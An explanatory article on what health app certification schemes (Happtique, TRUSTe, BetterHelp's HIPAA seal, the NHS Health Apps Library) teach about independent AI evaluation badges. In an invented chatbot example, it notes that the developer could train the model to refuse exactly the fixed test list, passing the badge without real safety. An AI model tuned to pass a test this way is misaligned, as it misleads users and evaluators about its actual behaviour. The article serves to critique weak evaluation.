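# What health app certification teaches about independent AI evaluation badges

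## What a health app certificate and an AI evaluation badge each claim

Health app certification is the practice of checking health software for phones and tablets and telling the public which products have passed. The software ranges from step counters and sleep trackers to programs that help people live with diabetes. Health services, hospitals, companies and regulators have run such schemes since about 2013. Some give the developer a seal to show on its website, while others publish a score, a letter grade or a library of recommended apps. Each of these is a badge, a public sign that a product has passed. The badge is based on a certification, which is a statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets stated criteria. The assessor is whoever makes the judgement. Many health schemes called certification "accreditation", but strictly, accreditation means approving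 the assessors. *The certification of health apps* (Kalra and Kolitsi, 2023) uses the word in this strict sense when it describes a European plan to accredit organisations that will then assess apps.

AI developers have begun to acquire badges too. An AI evaluation badge is a public sign that an outside organisation has tested an AI model or product, or has audited the company behind it. Health app schemes are older, and researchers have since tested some of the apps that carried a badge. Their findings can help people judge what an AI badge is worth.

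### Why health apps attracted certifiers

Part of the reason is the number of apps. *Consumer Health Apps and Digital Health Tools Proliferate* (2021), a press release from the large health data company IQVIA, reported that more than 350,000 health apps were on the market by 2021 and that developers had released more than 90,000 new ones in 2020. The company called their quality inconsistent and advised consumers to be selective. The total has since stopped growing, and the IQVIA Institute's *Digital Health Trends 2024* (2024) put it at 337,000.

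Medical device law covers only some health apps. In the European Union, an app that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment counts as a medical device and needs a CE mark. For devices in the higher risk classes, an outside organisation called a notified body must first approve the product. Developers of devices in the lowest class, class I, declare conformity themselves, and no outsider checks the declaration. *Testing and Iterative Improvement of the CEN ISO/TS 82304-2* (Frey, Matei and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a large proportion of health apps are never assessed by a notified body, because they are in class I or are not medical devices. Even when a notified body assesses an app, it does not usually examine data privacy, and the public sees only the CE mark.

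Developers do not always follow the rules that apply to them, either. *Apps onder de medische hulpmiddelen wetgeving* (2019), a report by the Dutch public health institute RIVM, examined 271 apps and judged 21 percent of them, about 57, to be medical devices. RIVM could not find the required CE mark on more than half of those, but it had limited information and noted that the rules leave room for interpretation about which apps count as medical devices.

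The line between outside assessment and self-declaration has also moved since then, and may move again. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, medical software now usually falls into class IIa, so a notified body must assess it, and class I is only a fallback. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules, after an evaluation concluded that they caused unnecessary costs and delays (Amand-Eeckhout, *Medical devices*, 2026). The proposal was still in the legislative process in March 2026. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, expects some software to drop into lower classes and no longer need a notified body (*The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations*, 2025). Gleiss Lutz doubts that the proposed wording would achieve this.

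In the United States, the gap is wider for everyday products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease is not legally a medical device. For other low-risk wellness products, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chooses not to enforce its medical device rules. A wearable that tracks sleep can therefore go unregulated. It is unclear whether a wellness chatbot built on generative AI can too, since the FDA's updated guidance of January 2026 does not specifically address AI products.

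In the app store, people choose by stars and downloads. *Don't judge a book or health app by its cover* (Hyzy, Bond and colleagues, 2024) compared these with the scores that the Organisation for the Review of Care and Health Applications (ORCHA), a British assessment company, had given to 881 Android apps. ORCHA's reviewers answer about 300 questions on clinical backing, data privacy and usability. Users can judge some of this, such as whether an app is pleasant to use, but they can hardly tell where it sends their data. The correlation between star rating and overall score was -0.024, effectively zero. Apps with four stars or more had a median score of 60, and the eight apps with fewer than two stars had a median of 59. ORCHA supplied the data and employed some of the authors, and the result strictly shows only that ORCHA and the public disagree. But the paper also cites earlier comparisons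 with two other expert rating scales, which found no significant link with stars either.

### The six parts of a certificate

A full certificate states that on a given date, a named assessor, paid by a named party, examined specific evidence and found that a particular version of the product met specific criteria, and that the finding is valid until a set date. A badge reduces this to a green tick. To judge what the tick means, a reader needs the six details it leaves out: criteria, scope (which product, version, use and risks the certificate covers), evidence, assessor, payer and validity period (how long the verdict counts before someone must check again).

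Two invented products each carry a badge with the words "independently assessed". One is a sleep app that listens through the phone's microphone at night and produces a sleep score with some advice. The other is a general-purpose AI chatbot.

| Part | Sleep app | AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Has a privacy policy; encrypts the data it sends; bases its advice on published research | Refuses at least 95% of a fixed list of 1,000 requests for dangerous help |
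| Scope | Version 4.1 for Android; privacy and advice, but not the accuracy of the sleep score | The model released on 1 March, in English, with web search off; misuse, but not factual errors |
| Evidence | The developer's answers and documents | The assessor's own test runs |
| Assessor | A company that reviews apps for health services | A private testing laboratory |
| Payer | The developer | The developer |
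| Validity period | Two years | None stated |

Someone who buys the sleep app probably cares most about whether the sleep score is right, which the certificate doesn't cover. Nobody tested the chatbot with web search on, so its badge doesn't cover people who use it that way. Both badges are accurate, but people can easily read more into them than was assessed, even when the developer is honest and the assessor is competent.

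Criteria for health apps vary a good deal between assessors. The European and international specification that Frey and colleagues tested, CEN ISO/TS 82304-2, has 81 questions. Twelve collect background information and 69 count towards a grade from A to E, shown on a label modelled on the EU's energy label. *Frameworks for assessing digital health technologies* (2026), a scoping review, found 60 frameworks, 68 percent of them focused on health applications and 2 percent on technologies such as AI. Frey and colleagues report that the criteria in 12 assessments run by governments and health systems overlapped by less than half in some domains, so the same app may pass one assessment and fail another.

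The two invented products differ most in the strength of their evidence. The weakest kind is self-declaration, in which the developer answers the questions and nobody tests the answers. The next step up is document review. According to Kalra and Kolitsi, conformance with the European specification rests on the developer's documentation, including risk assessments, proof of benefit, security checks and plans for updates. In the pilot by Frey and colleagues, assessors read such files and also looked at relevant screens in the app. This took a median of almost nine hours per app for the assessor and about the same for the developer. To learn whether the sleep app encrypts its traffic, however, somebody has to intercept the traffic. The chatbot's certificate is stronger on this point because the laboratory ran the product itself, but its scope is limited to 1,000 requests.

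Hyzy and colleagues warn that regular updates may have changed the apps they studied since ORCHA scored them. A two-year certificate for version 4.1 of the sleep app may remain valid for 23 months after version 4.1 is replaced.

### Selection, improvement and user choice

The claim that a certification scheme works can mean three different things, and people who defend certification often conflate them. The assessors may have picked out products that were already better than the rest, developers may have fixed their products to pass, or the badge may have changed what people install and what doctors recommend. Any one of these can happen without the other two, so each needs its own evidence.

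To show that certification selects better products, someone has to test certified and uncertified products of the same kind on the same measures, preferably without knowing which are certified. The assessor's own score cannot be one of those measures, because products had to score well on it to be certified. Applicants that failed make the best comparison group, if the scheme discloses them.

Improvement is harder to establish. It requires testing the same product before the developer applied and after the verdict, and comparing it with similar products whose developers never applied, because apps change with every update anyway. A rising score is not enough. Hyzy and colleagues mention that ORCHA, for example, gives developers time to contest its findings and may amend them when a developer supplies more information. This is fair to developers, but it means the sleep app's score can rise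 because someone found a missing file, even if the code hasn't changed.

The best evidence on whether a badge affects users' choices would come from an experiment that shows the badge to some people and not others, then counts what each group installs. Comparing downloads before and after a listing would provide weaker evidence. In the ORCHA data, downloads had a correlation of -0.011 with the overall score, which hints that the scores had little influence on choice. However, nobody recorded who had seen a score, so the figure cannot separate people who ignored the scores from people who had never heard of them. A badge that does influence choice can also do harm if the assessors have selected badly, because it sends people to poor products with more confidence than they had before.

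A high pass rate does not show that the certified apps are sound. If 100 sleep apps apply and all pass, they may all be sound, or 30 may leak personal data without the assessor noticing, because the assessor checked only that each app had a privacy policy. Similarly, with no independent test, earlier score or comparison group, a score of 95 out of 100 cannot show that an app is better than its rivals or better than it used to be. Agreement between two assessors does not help much, even after a statistical correction for chance agreement, because both may have relied on the same inaccurate document.

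Pass rates also leave out developers who withdraw before finishing. In the pilot of the European specification, 24 apps finished and 20 dropped out. Frey and colleagues think this did little to distort their findings, since many developers left before seeing the guidance, only three left after starting to gather material, and the pilot offered no label. That seems reasonable for a pilot, but in a scheme that awards a label, developers who expect to fail have a much better reason to withdraw.

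### When certification is a checkbox exercise

It is easy to call a certification scheme a "checkbox exercise", and the scheme's managers can do little to refute the charge without a testable definition. A usable one is that a scheme is a checkbox exercise to the extent that certified products fail its own criteria when someone tests them.

To check whether a scheme's assessors applied its standard, a researcher must test certified apps against the scheme's own criteria. If the apps fall short of a stricter standard, that reflects the standard the scheme chose and doesn't show whether the assessors applied it. The researcher must also test the version that the certificate covers, within its validity period. Otherwise a failure may only show that the product changed after an honest check. One failure proves little, because any assessor makes mistakes. The share of certified products that fail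 and the seriousness of the failures matter more.

The British National Health Service (NHS) gave researchers an early chance to run such a test with its first library of health apps. *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps* (Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues, 2015) assessed 79 of the 88 apps in the library in July 2013. According to *Technology Matters*, a commentary on mental health apps, the NHS suspended the library in 2015 after this and other research raised concerns about data security and the evidence behind the listed apps.

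The definition is narrow and excludes schemes whose assessors properly check weak criteria. If the criterion is merely that a privacy policy exists, an app can leak data and still pass every honest retest. Similarly, the chatbot's developer could train it to refuse exactly the 1,000 requests on the list. A second laboratory using the same list would confirm the result, but the chatbot might respond very differently to 1,000 new requests of the same kind. Weak criteria are better treated separately from the checkbox problem because they need rewriting, whereas a checkbox exercise needs assessors who test.

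### How much of the market the schemes reached

Organisations that assess health apps have covered only a small share of the market. A 2024 systematic review, cited by Frey and colleagues and written by several of them, examined the libraries of 24 organisations that assess digital health products. The median library held 45 evaluated products, most of them health apps, or about one for every 7,800 of the 350,000 apps on the market. The second NHS library listed just over 70 apps, according to *Digital health* (2019). ORCHA has assessed far more. It supplied Hyzy and colleagues with 2,127 assessments from a single year, but that is still only 0.6 percent of the market.

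The schemes probably covered more of what people use than the raw counts suggest, however, because most health apps have few users. Users had installed 83 percent of health apps fewer than 5,000 times each, and those apps together made up less than 1 percent of all downloads, according to Verdict's *Over 350,000 digital health apps on thriving market, finds IQVIA report*. A library could leave them all out and still cover almost all downloads. ORCHA's selection also leans towards popular apps. Of the 881 Android apps in the study by Hyzy and colleagues, only 202, or 23 percent, had fewer than 5,000 downloads, and 167 had a million or more. The schemes' actual share of use is unknown, since a median of 45 products doesn't show which products those were.

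One obstacle to assessing more apps is labour. At the pilot's median of almost nine hours per app, assessing all 350,000 apps once would take some three million hours, or about 1,900 people working for a year. The 90,000 apps added in 2020 would have occupied nearly 500 people full time, not counting rechecks after updates. Another obstacle is developers' willingness. Frey and colleagues suspect that many see too little reward in a badge that brings few new users and no payment from health systems, and that small companies cannot afford the work. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* (Frey, Leigh and colleagues, 2025) used a survey experiment to predict that 88.6 percent of developers would seek an assessment on the terms they liked best, 49.2 percent on middling terms and 12.4 percent on the worst. These predictions rest on stated preferences, and developers may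 well be less keen in practice. Easier terms would presumably attract more of them, but a badge that is easy to get may appeal most to developers with something to hide, which economists call adverse selection.

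## Seals displayed by developers: TRUSTe, Happtique and BetterHelp

Happtique, a company founded by the business arm of the Greater New York Hospital Association, spent nearly two years preparing to certify health apps. It suspended its list of certified apps less than two weeks after announcing it, because a software developer had tested two of the apps and found users' passwords in plain text. TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, lasted much longer and had far more customers, and an economist's study of it shows how adverse selection can affect a badge. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, displayed a seal for seven years although no outside body had assessed the service.

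### What Happtique's seal promised

Happtique published draft standards in July 2012 and final ones on 27 February 2013. They covered operability (whether the app works as described), privacy, security and content (Pennic, 2013, *Happtique Publishes Final Standards for Mobile Health App Certification Program*). Happtique consulted the FDA and several other federal agencies, but none endorsed the standards. The standards didn't cover whether an app improved anyone's health. Happtique described the 2012 draft as "not designed to determine clinical efficacy", and a commentator for the trade site MedCity News doubted that the final version would help people learn "whether the apps actually do some good".

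Each app had to pass two assessments. Intertek, an international testing company, checked operability, privacy and security. Clinicians then reviewed the content, after disclosing any conflicts of interest. Developers also submitted their privacy policy, the sources for their content and, where the law required it, proof of FDA approval. A certificate lasted two years and covered only the submitted version. As designed, this process was stronger than the document review in the later European pilot, because a testing company was supposed to examine the software itself.

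On 2 December 2013, Happtique (2013) announced its first certified apps. Its president, Corey Ackerman, said that when doctors and patients see the seal, "they know that they can trust the app".

Sources disagree about how many apps passed. Happtique's announcement gives 19. The trade site Telecare Aware noticed that the list counts one product, GreatCall's UrgentCare, twice, which would leave 18 different products (*Happtique halts app certification on data security concerns*). Dolan gives 16 in *Happtique suspends mobile health app certification program* but doesn't explain the difference.

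### Harold Smith's test of two certified apps

Harold Smith III was chief executive of the health software company Monkton Health and had earlier built a medication reminder app that he sold to the pharmacy chain Walgreens. He had criticised Happtique's programme on his blog in March 2013, nine months before the first certificates, partly because the panel behind the standards had no security expert. Telecare Aware reports that Happtique did not address his concerns when he or someone else contacted it.

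After the December announcement, Smith picked two of the certified apps, MyNetDiary's Diabetes Tracker and TactioHealth5, and said he chose them at random. Both stored user names and passwords in plain text files that anyone with access could read, and both stored health data without encryption.

Smith then tried a "man in the middle" attack, in which the tester places a computer between the app and its server and has it pose as the server. If the app doesn't properly verify the server's identity, the computer can decrypt the app's data, copy it and pass it on without the user noticing. Both apps failed this test. According to Telecare Aware, neither sent health data securely, while Dolan says that only one failed to use HTTPS, the standard encryption for web traffic. Both accounts could be right if the other app used HTTPS but accepted the tester's computer as the server.

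All of these flaws fall under Happtique's security standards, which were meant to ensure that apps had safeguards for user data. Exposed health records are arguably a privacy failure too. Happtique said the complaint concerned the test results for one standard, but didn't say which.

Smith told both developers and Happtique what he had found, and published it when several days passed without a satisfactory answer. Fierce Healthcare's *Happtique suspends mHealth app certification program* quotes him as asking, "How did anyone miss such massive security holes?" Happtique discussed the matter with Intertek and suspended the registry. MedCity News' *Happtique suspends mhealth app certification program after software developer exposes security shortcomings* quotes its statement that "we are not satisfied that current testing methodologies appropriately evaluate our standards". Although Happtique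 blamed the tests, it also posted revised standards within days, which Telecare Aware thought looked like a "slapdash fix".

MyNetDiary's chief executive, Sergey Oreshko, told MedCity News that the company had already encrypted the credentials and moved to HTTPS, and that the corrected app was in Apple's store. The trade press reports included no reply from Tactio. A Happtique certificate covered only one version of an app, so MyNetDiary's certificate applied to the version with the readable passwords and not to the corrected one.

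Two apps are a small sample, but if Smith chose them at random, serious flaws were probably common among the certified apps. If only four of the 16 had such flaws, the chance of drawing two flawed ones would be 4/16 × 3/15, or 5 percent. But Smith may not have chosen at random. A developer looking for security holes has good reason to choose apps that hold passwords and medical data, and some apps on Happtique's list, such as Amazing Abs, probably held less sensitive data.

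Smith's test suggests that Happtique's certification was close to a checkbox exercise. Both apps failed on security, which Happtique claimed to have checked, and they failed within days of the announcement, so later updates probably don't explain the failures. Smith didn't test uncertified apps, so the test can't show whether Happtique had selected better apps than average. Happtique said that developers had made "appropriate adjustments" to pass. That may be true, but the only repairs described publicly followed Smith's test.

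### TRUSTe and the websites that carried its seal

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit and became a for-profit company in 2008. Websites that met its privacy requirements displayed its seal, and visitors could click it to check who held it and when it was valid. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

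In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether websites with a seal were safer than those without one. The study covered roughly the half million sites that were most popular according to a large US internet provider, and compared members of two seal programmes with the rest. The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. The software also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this in the paper.

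| Group of sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Most sites with the TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, but they were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Site complexity might explain this, since a site with forms and downloads has more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and may also be more likely to want a seal. When Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, the gap shrank but remained statistically significant. It also persisted after adjusting for popularity and type of web address.

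### How a badge can lower the odds

Adverse selection explains how the certified group could be worse than the rest despite passing a check, even a weak one. The assessor sees only the sites that apply. A company that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses gains a good deal from a seal, while a well-known honest company gains little because people already trust it.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 websites, 900 are honest and 100 are not. Ten percent of the honest sites (90) and 30 percent of the dishonest ones (30) apply for a seal. If the assessor passes everyone, 120 sites carry the seal and 90 of them, or 75 percent, are honest. A visitor who knows nothing else about a site should therefore lower the estimated chance that it is honest from 90 percent to 75 percent after seeing the seal.

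Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(honest | seal) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.75

The first number in each product is the share of that group that gets the seal, and the second is the group's share of all sites. Edelman shows that a seal raises the probability that a site is honest only if honest sites are more likely to hold it than dishonest ones. In the example, the assessor would have to reject two thirds of the dishonest applicants and none of the honest ones just to make the seal neutral. In Edelman's data, 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites held a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones.

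Edelman offers two reasons why such a seal can survive. Some visitors may never learn what it is worth, and others may learn slowly, so that later members benefit from the good reputation of early ones. The membership lists fit the second explanation. The untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members rose from 1.8 percent of 1,467 sites in January 2000 to 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is lower than the 5.4 percent in the table because the table covers only members among the most popular sites. The trend is less certain than the main result, because Edelman had no old safety ratings and had to judge past members by their later behaviour.

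### What TRUSTe replied

Edelman published an early version of the study in 2006, and TRUSTe (2006) rejected it the same month. The company said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy.

In the example above, rejecting 12 percent of applicants is not enough to make seal holders more honest than websites in general. The assessor turns away about 14 of the 120 applicants. Even if all 14 are dishonest, 16 dishonest sites still get the seal, and only 85 percent of seal holders are honest, compared with 90 percent of all websites.

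TRUSTe's objection about scope was stronger. The rules for its website seal didn't limit what software a site offered or how many emails it sent. SiteAdvisor marked sites down for both, so a site could fail Edelman's test without breaking any of TRUSTe's rules. For example, MaxMoolah, which offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partner offers, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share email addresses. A single address given to the site received 485 emails a week. Edelman argues that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct and don't know its rules. That seems right, but it means the study measures how much the seal should reassure a visitor, not how carefully TRUSTe applied its own criteria.

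TRUSTe also went through the four sites Edelman had singled out. Two, including MaxMoolah, were no longer in the programme. The third had never been certified and was on TRUSTe's public list because of a database error. The fourth was still certified and would have to submit its software to a new programme. Carolyn Hodge, commenting on TRUSTe's behalf, credited Edelman with the departures and said TRUSTe's own job was to make companies change their practices.

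Huckvale and colleagues, who tested apps listed by the NHS, cite evidence that privacy seals modestly improved what websites disclosed. This is compatible with Edelman's result, because a site can describe its data practices more clearly without changing them. For example, MaxMoolah's policy permitted the sharing that filled people's inboxes.

The other seal in the study, BBBOnLine's, did better. Its issuer, the Better Business Bureau (BBB), required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and evaluated applicants in detail, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Only three of BBBOnLine's 287 sites (1 percent) were untrustworthy. However, the difference from other sites is not statistically significant, and it reverses among complex sites. The stricter seal seems to have avoided the clear adverse selection found at TRUSTe, but it is uncertain whether it picked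 out better sites.

### When the developer pays the certifier

Both seal programmes charged the companies they certified, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and up to $7,000 at BBBOnLine. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, an accompanying post by Edelman, points out the conflict of interest: a certifier that earns money for each certificate and nothing for a rejection has little reason to write tough rules. Withdrawing a certificate also costs the certifier next year's fee.

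According to Edelman, TRUSTe revoked two certificates in its first ten years and concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change anything. TRUSTe disputed that its enforcement was lax and pointed out that it had publicly expelled Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later sued.

Charging applicants can't be the whole explanation, though, because BBBOnLine charged similar fees and was stricter. Its strictness limited its uptake. The programme had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications and eventually closed to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had chosen to join. Companies looking for a seal could go to TRUSTe instead. The conflict of interest may therefore cause most of its harm through competition between certifiers, because applicants can choose the easier one.

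Happtique funded its programme by charging for applications. MedCity News reported a fee of $2,000 to $3,000 and a target of 30 days for a verdict. An application fee is better than a fee for passing, because the certifier can keep it after a rejection, but the certifier still needs applicants. Only ten companies took part, with 19 entries between them. At the full $3,000 per entry, Happtique would have received $57,000 towards technical testing, clinical reviewers and its own staff. A programme with so few customers has a reason not to drive them away, although there is no evidence that Happtique or Intertek passed bad apps to please customers, and poor test methods would explain the failure just as well. An assessor whose income comes from AI developers may face the same pressure.

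### The yearly checks that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe's website said that every company with a seal had to be recertified each year. The review was supposed to catch changes such as new uses of personal data or a new owner. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, alleges that TRUSTe skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013 while companies continued to display their seals.

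TRUSTe answered that it had missed less than 10 percent of the reviews due, all for clients with multiyear contracts. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, said most of these clients had signed for two years and were reviewed every other year, according to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014). If both sides' figures are right, more than 10,000 reviews were due in the period. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that Babel regretted the lapses but called them isolated.

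The complaint doesn't estimate how many of the unchecked companies had broken TRUSTe's rules, so it can't be used to judge how much harm the gaps did. A second charge is better evidence of the quality of the reviews that did take place. Before 2008, TRUSTe had required its clients to describe it in their privacy policies as an "independent, non-profit organization". After it became a for-profit company, many clients left this now-false description in, some until autumn 2013. TRUSTe recertified them even though its assessors were supposed to review those policies.

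TRUSTe settled with the FTC in November 2014 and paid $200,000. Under the settlement, it may not misrepresent how or how often it certifies companies, and it must give the FTC more detail about its children's privacy programme.

### BetterHelp's HIPAA seal

BetterHelp matches people with therapists they talk to by video, phone or text. From September 2013 to December 2020, its websites displayed a seal with the word "HIPAA", the name of the US law that protects certain health information. The seal appeared on every page, next to seals from real outside organisations, and customer service staff told people the company was "HIPAA certified".

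No government agency or other outside body had ever reviewed BetterHelp's practices for compliance with the law, according to the FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023). The law firm Choate advises companies not to display HIPAA seals because no organisation has the authority to certify HIPAA compliance, so BetterHelp could not have obtained an official certificate. The Happtique and TRUSTe seals were backed by at least some checking, whereas BetterHelp's had no certification behind it, and visitors had no easy way to tell it from the seals beside it.

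Meanwhile, BetterHelp was using its visitors' data for advertising. The FTC's complaint, which Clym's *FTC Settles Charges For Use Of Sensitive Data For Advertising* reproduces, alleges that the company uploaded more than 7 million email addresses to Facebook in 2017 and 2018. Facebook matched over 4 million of them to user accounts, and BetterHelp used the lists to advertise to these people and find others like them. In January 2019, BetterHelp gave Snapchat the email and IP addresses of about 5.6 million visitors.

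The email addresses were themselves sensitive because BetterHelp collected them only from people seeking therapy. The company scrambled the addresses before sending them, but Facebook could still match them to its users, which was the purpose of the upload. BetterHelp also passed on some answers from its intake questionnaire. When someone answered that they had been in therapy before, the website sent Facebook a signal with the harmless-sounding label "AddToWishlist". A junior marketing analyst then told Facebook what the label meant. According to the FTC, this revealed the therapy history of more than 1.5 million people.

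A test like Smith's might have caught the questionnaire signals, because they went out from the user's own browser or app, where a tester can intercept them. BetterHelp's staff uploaded the email lists separately, so nothing in the app would have revealed them. An assessor could have found those uploads only by examining what the company did with its data after collecting it.

BetterHelp displayed the seal without any outside review and removed it in December 2020, after the FTC had demanded information from the company. In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, most of which has since gone to customers as refunds. The FTC's final order, *In the Matter of BetterHelp, Inc*, bars the company from sharing health data for advertising and from misrepresenting any certification. It also requires BetterHelp to have an independent assessor review its privacy practices every two years for 20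 years.

BetterHelp admitted no wrongdoing. In its public response, it described its advertising as "industry-standard practice" and said it had never shared members' names or clinical data from therapy sessions with advertisers. It also announced a new certificate for its website, this time from an outside organisation, HITRUST, which it presented as the gold standard for protecting information. BetterHelp didn't say in the announcement when the certificate expires or whether it covers sharing data with advertisers, the subject of the FTC case.

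## The NHS Health Apps Library, 2013 to 2015

The NHS Health Apps Library was a public list of apps run by England's health service, unlike Happtique and TRUSTe, which were private companies that needed paying applicants. Its badge was the NHS name. The library opened in March 2013 and closed in October 2015. Three weeks before it closed, researchers reported that many of its apps handled personal data carelessly. Another article soon found that few of its apps for depression and anxiety came with any evidence that they worked.

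### How an app entered the library

Patients and clinicians had told the NHS that they faced a large number of health apps and couldn't tell which were clinically safe. In December 2012, the NHS Commissioning Board (soon renamed NHS England) invited developers to submit apps for a new review, and it was still working out the review process when the library opened (Digital Health News, 2013). The library launched with about 70 of the roughly 13,000 apps on the market that claimed to give medical advice (NHS Commissioning Board, 2013). Tim Kelsey, the Board's national director for patients and information, said the library gave apps "an NHS stamp of approval".

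To be listed, an app had to be clinically safe, be relevant to people in England, and comply with the Data Protection Act, the British privacy law of the time. A spokesperson for NHS Choices, the website that hosted the library, gave these criteria in Digital Health News' *NHS-backed apps put patient data at risk* (2015). The NHS reviewed clinical safety itself, and PMLive's *NHS launches health app library* reported that the NHS was applying health technology safety standards to apps for the first time.

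The data protection check was much less thorough. Developers had to declare any data their app sent over the internet. If it sent any, they had to prove that they had registered with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps* reports these requirements from a freedom of information request and describes the check as substantially self-declaration.

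Registration commits an organisation to data protection principles, such as telling people how it will use their data and keeping that data secure. But it doesn't show how a particular app works. A developer could show the same proof of registration for an app that encrypts everything and for one that sends passwords in plain text.

### Six months with 79 apps

Kit Huckvale, a doctor and researcher at Imperial College London, and colleagues wanted to know whether Happtique's failure was a one-off. They tested 79 of the 88 apps that were in the library in July 2013. They excluded the other nine under rules set in advance, for example because an app wouldn't start or cost more than $50. Harold Smith had tested only two of Happtique's apps, but this sample covered nearly the whole list, so it wasn't a selection of suspicious apps.

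Two researchers used the apps from August 2013 to January 2014. They worked through every screen and entered invented but medically plausible details. They then kept using the apps, sometimes daily and sometimes only occasionally, because an app may send some data, such as usage summaries, only rarely. They installed no updates during these six months, so the results describe one version of each app.

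To see what the apps sent, the researchers copied all the traffic between the phones and the internet, using the same "man in the middle" technique as Smith. Unlike Smith, they first changed a setting on the test phones so that they could read encrypted traffic too. This showed them more of the data, but they could no longer tell whether an app on an ordinary phone would have accepted an impostor server, the weakness Smith had looked for. Some apps that they counted as encrypting data might have failed Smith's test, so their figures may make the apps look more secure than they were.

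At the end, the researchers copied the files each app had left on the phone and checked whether the app had encrypted them. They repeated some of the intercepted requests without valid login details to see whether the server would still return data. They also collected privacy policies from the apps, the app stores and the developers' websites, and compared what the policies disclosed with what the apps had done.

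Huckvale and a co-author had developed one of the 79 apps. Another author tested that app, and someone outside the group checked the result.

### What the apps sent and stored

| Finding | Apps | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Sent data of any kind to an online service | 70 | 79 tested |
| Encrypted the personal or sensitive data they stored on the phone | 0 | 42 that stored such data |
| Sent strong identifiers, such as an email address or full name | 35 | 70 that sent data |
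| Sent strong identifiers without encryption | 23 | 35 that sent them |
| Sent health or other sensitive data without encryption | 6 | 12 that sent such data |
| Sent health data and strong identifiers together without encryption | 4 | 79 tested |
| Had a server that gave out users' data without authorisation | 2 | 27 with a server interface for the app |

The 70 apps in the first row sent data, which is not a fault in itself. Of these, 61 fetched content the user had asked for, such as search results. The BBC's *NHS-approved apps found 'leaking' ID data* overstates the finding by reporting that 70 apps sent personal data.

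The 23 apps that sent strong identifiers without encryption are a bigger concern. Five of them sent login details this way. Many people reuse passwords, so someone who intercepts one can try it on the victim's email or bank account. Huckvale and colleagues considered identity theft a greater danger than the exposure of medical details. Four apps exposed both identifying and medical information. Two of these sent it to the developer's server and two to another company's cloud service.

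The lack of encryption on the phone matters mostly when the phone is lost or stolen. Twenty-one apps asked for a password or PIN, which could lead users to think their data was safe. In about half of these apps, the researchers could easily find the login details in the stored files.

The two server flaws exposed other people's data as well as the user's own. One server had no access control. The other was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker rewrites a request so that the database returns someone else's records. The researchers confirmed this by retrieving the data of a second user they had invented. In *Study reveals privacy risks in 'trusted' health apps* (Abbany, 2015), Huckvale said that they had found no evidence that criminals had exploited any of these weaknesses, and that the study wasn't designed to look for it.

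All the weaknesses were on a standard list of the ten main security risks for mobile apps, and finding many of them took little technical knowledge.

### What the privacy policies left out

Fifty-three of the 79 apps had some form of privacy policy. Forty-eight apps had a policy on an associated website, but only eight of these policies mentioned the app. The rest were presumably written for the organisation or its website. An assessor who checks only whether a policy exists would accept them all. Seven of the 35 apps that sent strong identifiers had no policy.

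Of the 49 apps that sent data and had a policy, 38 sent at least one type of data that the policy didn't cover. Some of these omissions were minor, but 23 apps did not fully disclose that they would send strong identifiers, and 12 did not tell users that they sent data about how people used the app.

Some findings favoured the apps, which Huckvale described to Digital Health News as "leaky, but not clearly creepy". No app sent data that its policy had explicitly said it would not send. Seven of the eight apps that promised to collect data anonymously did so, while the eighth used a fixed number that identified the device. No app deliberately sent strong identifiers or sensitive information to advertisers. Fourteen apps did send some data to advertisers or marketing companies, mostly because they displayed web pages containing tracking code. In five cases this could have revealed which health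 topics someone had looked up, though not the person's name.

The finding about broken promises is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can't break a privacy policy by sending a type of data the policy never mentions. The finding about advertisers is more reassuring, but the study could track only what left the phone, not what developers did with the data afterwards. It would have missed something like BetterHelp's uploads of email addresses to Facebook.

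### Whether the listed apps were better than the rest

Huckvale and colleagues tested only apps from the library, so their study can't show whether the NHS had picked out better ones. Two other studies allow a rough comparison on privacy policies. *Assessment of the Fairness of Privacy Policies of Mobile Health Apps* describes a 2013 assessment by Sunyaev and colleagues, who found policies for only 183 of the 600 most commonly used health apps (31 percent). *Mobile Apps for Bipolar Disorder* reports policies for 18 of 82 apps (22 percent). The library's rate of 67 percent seems much higher.

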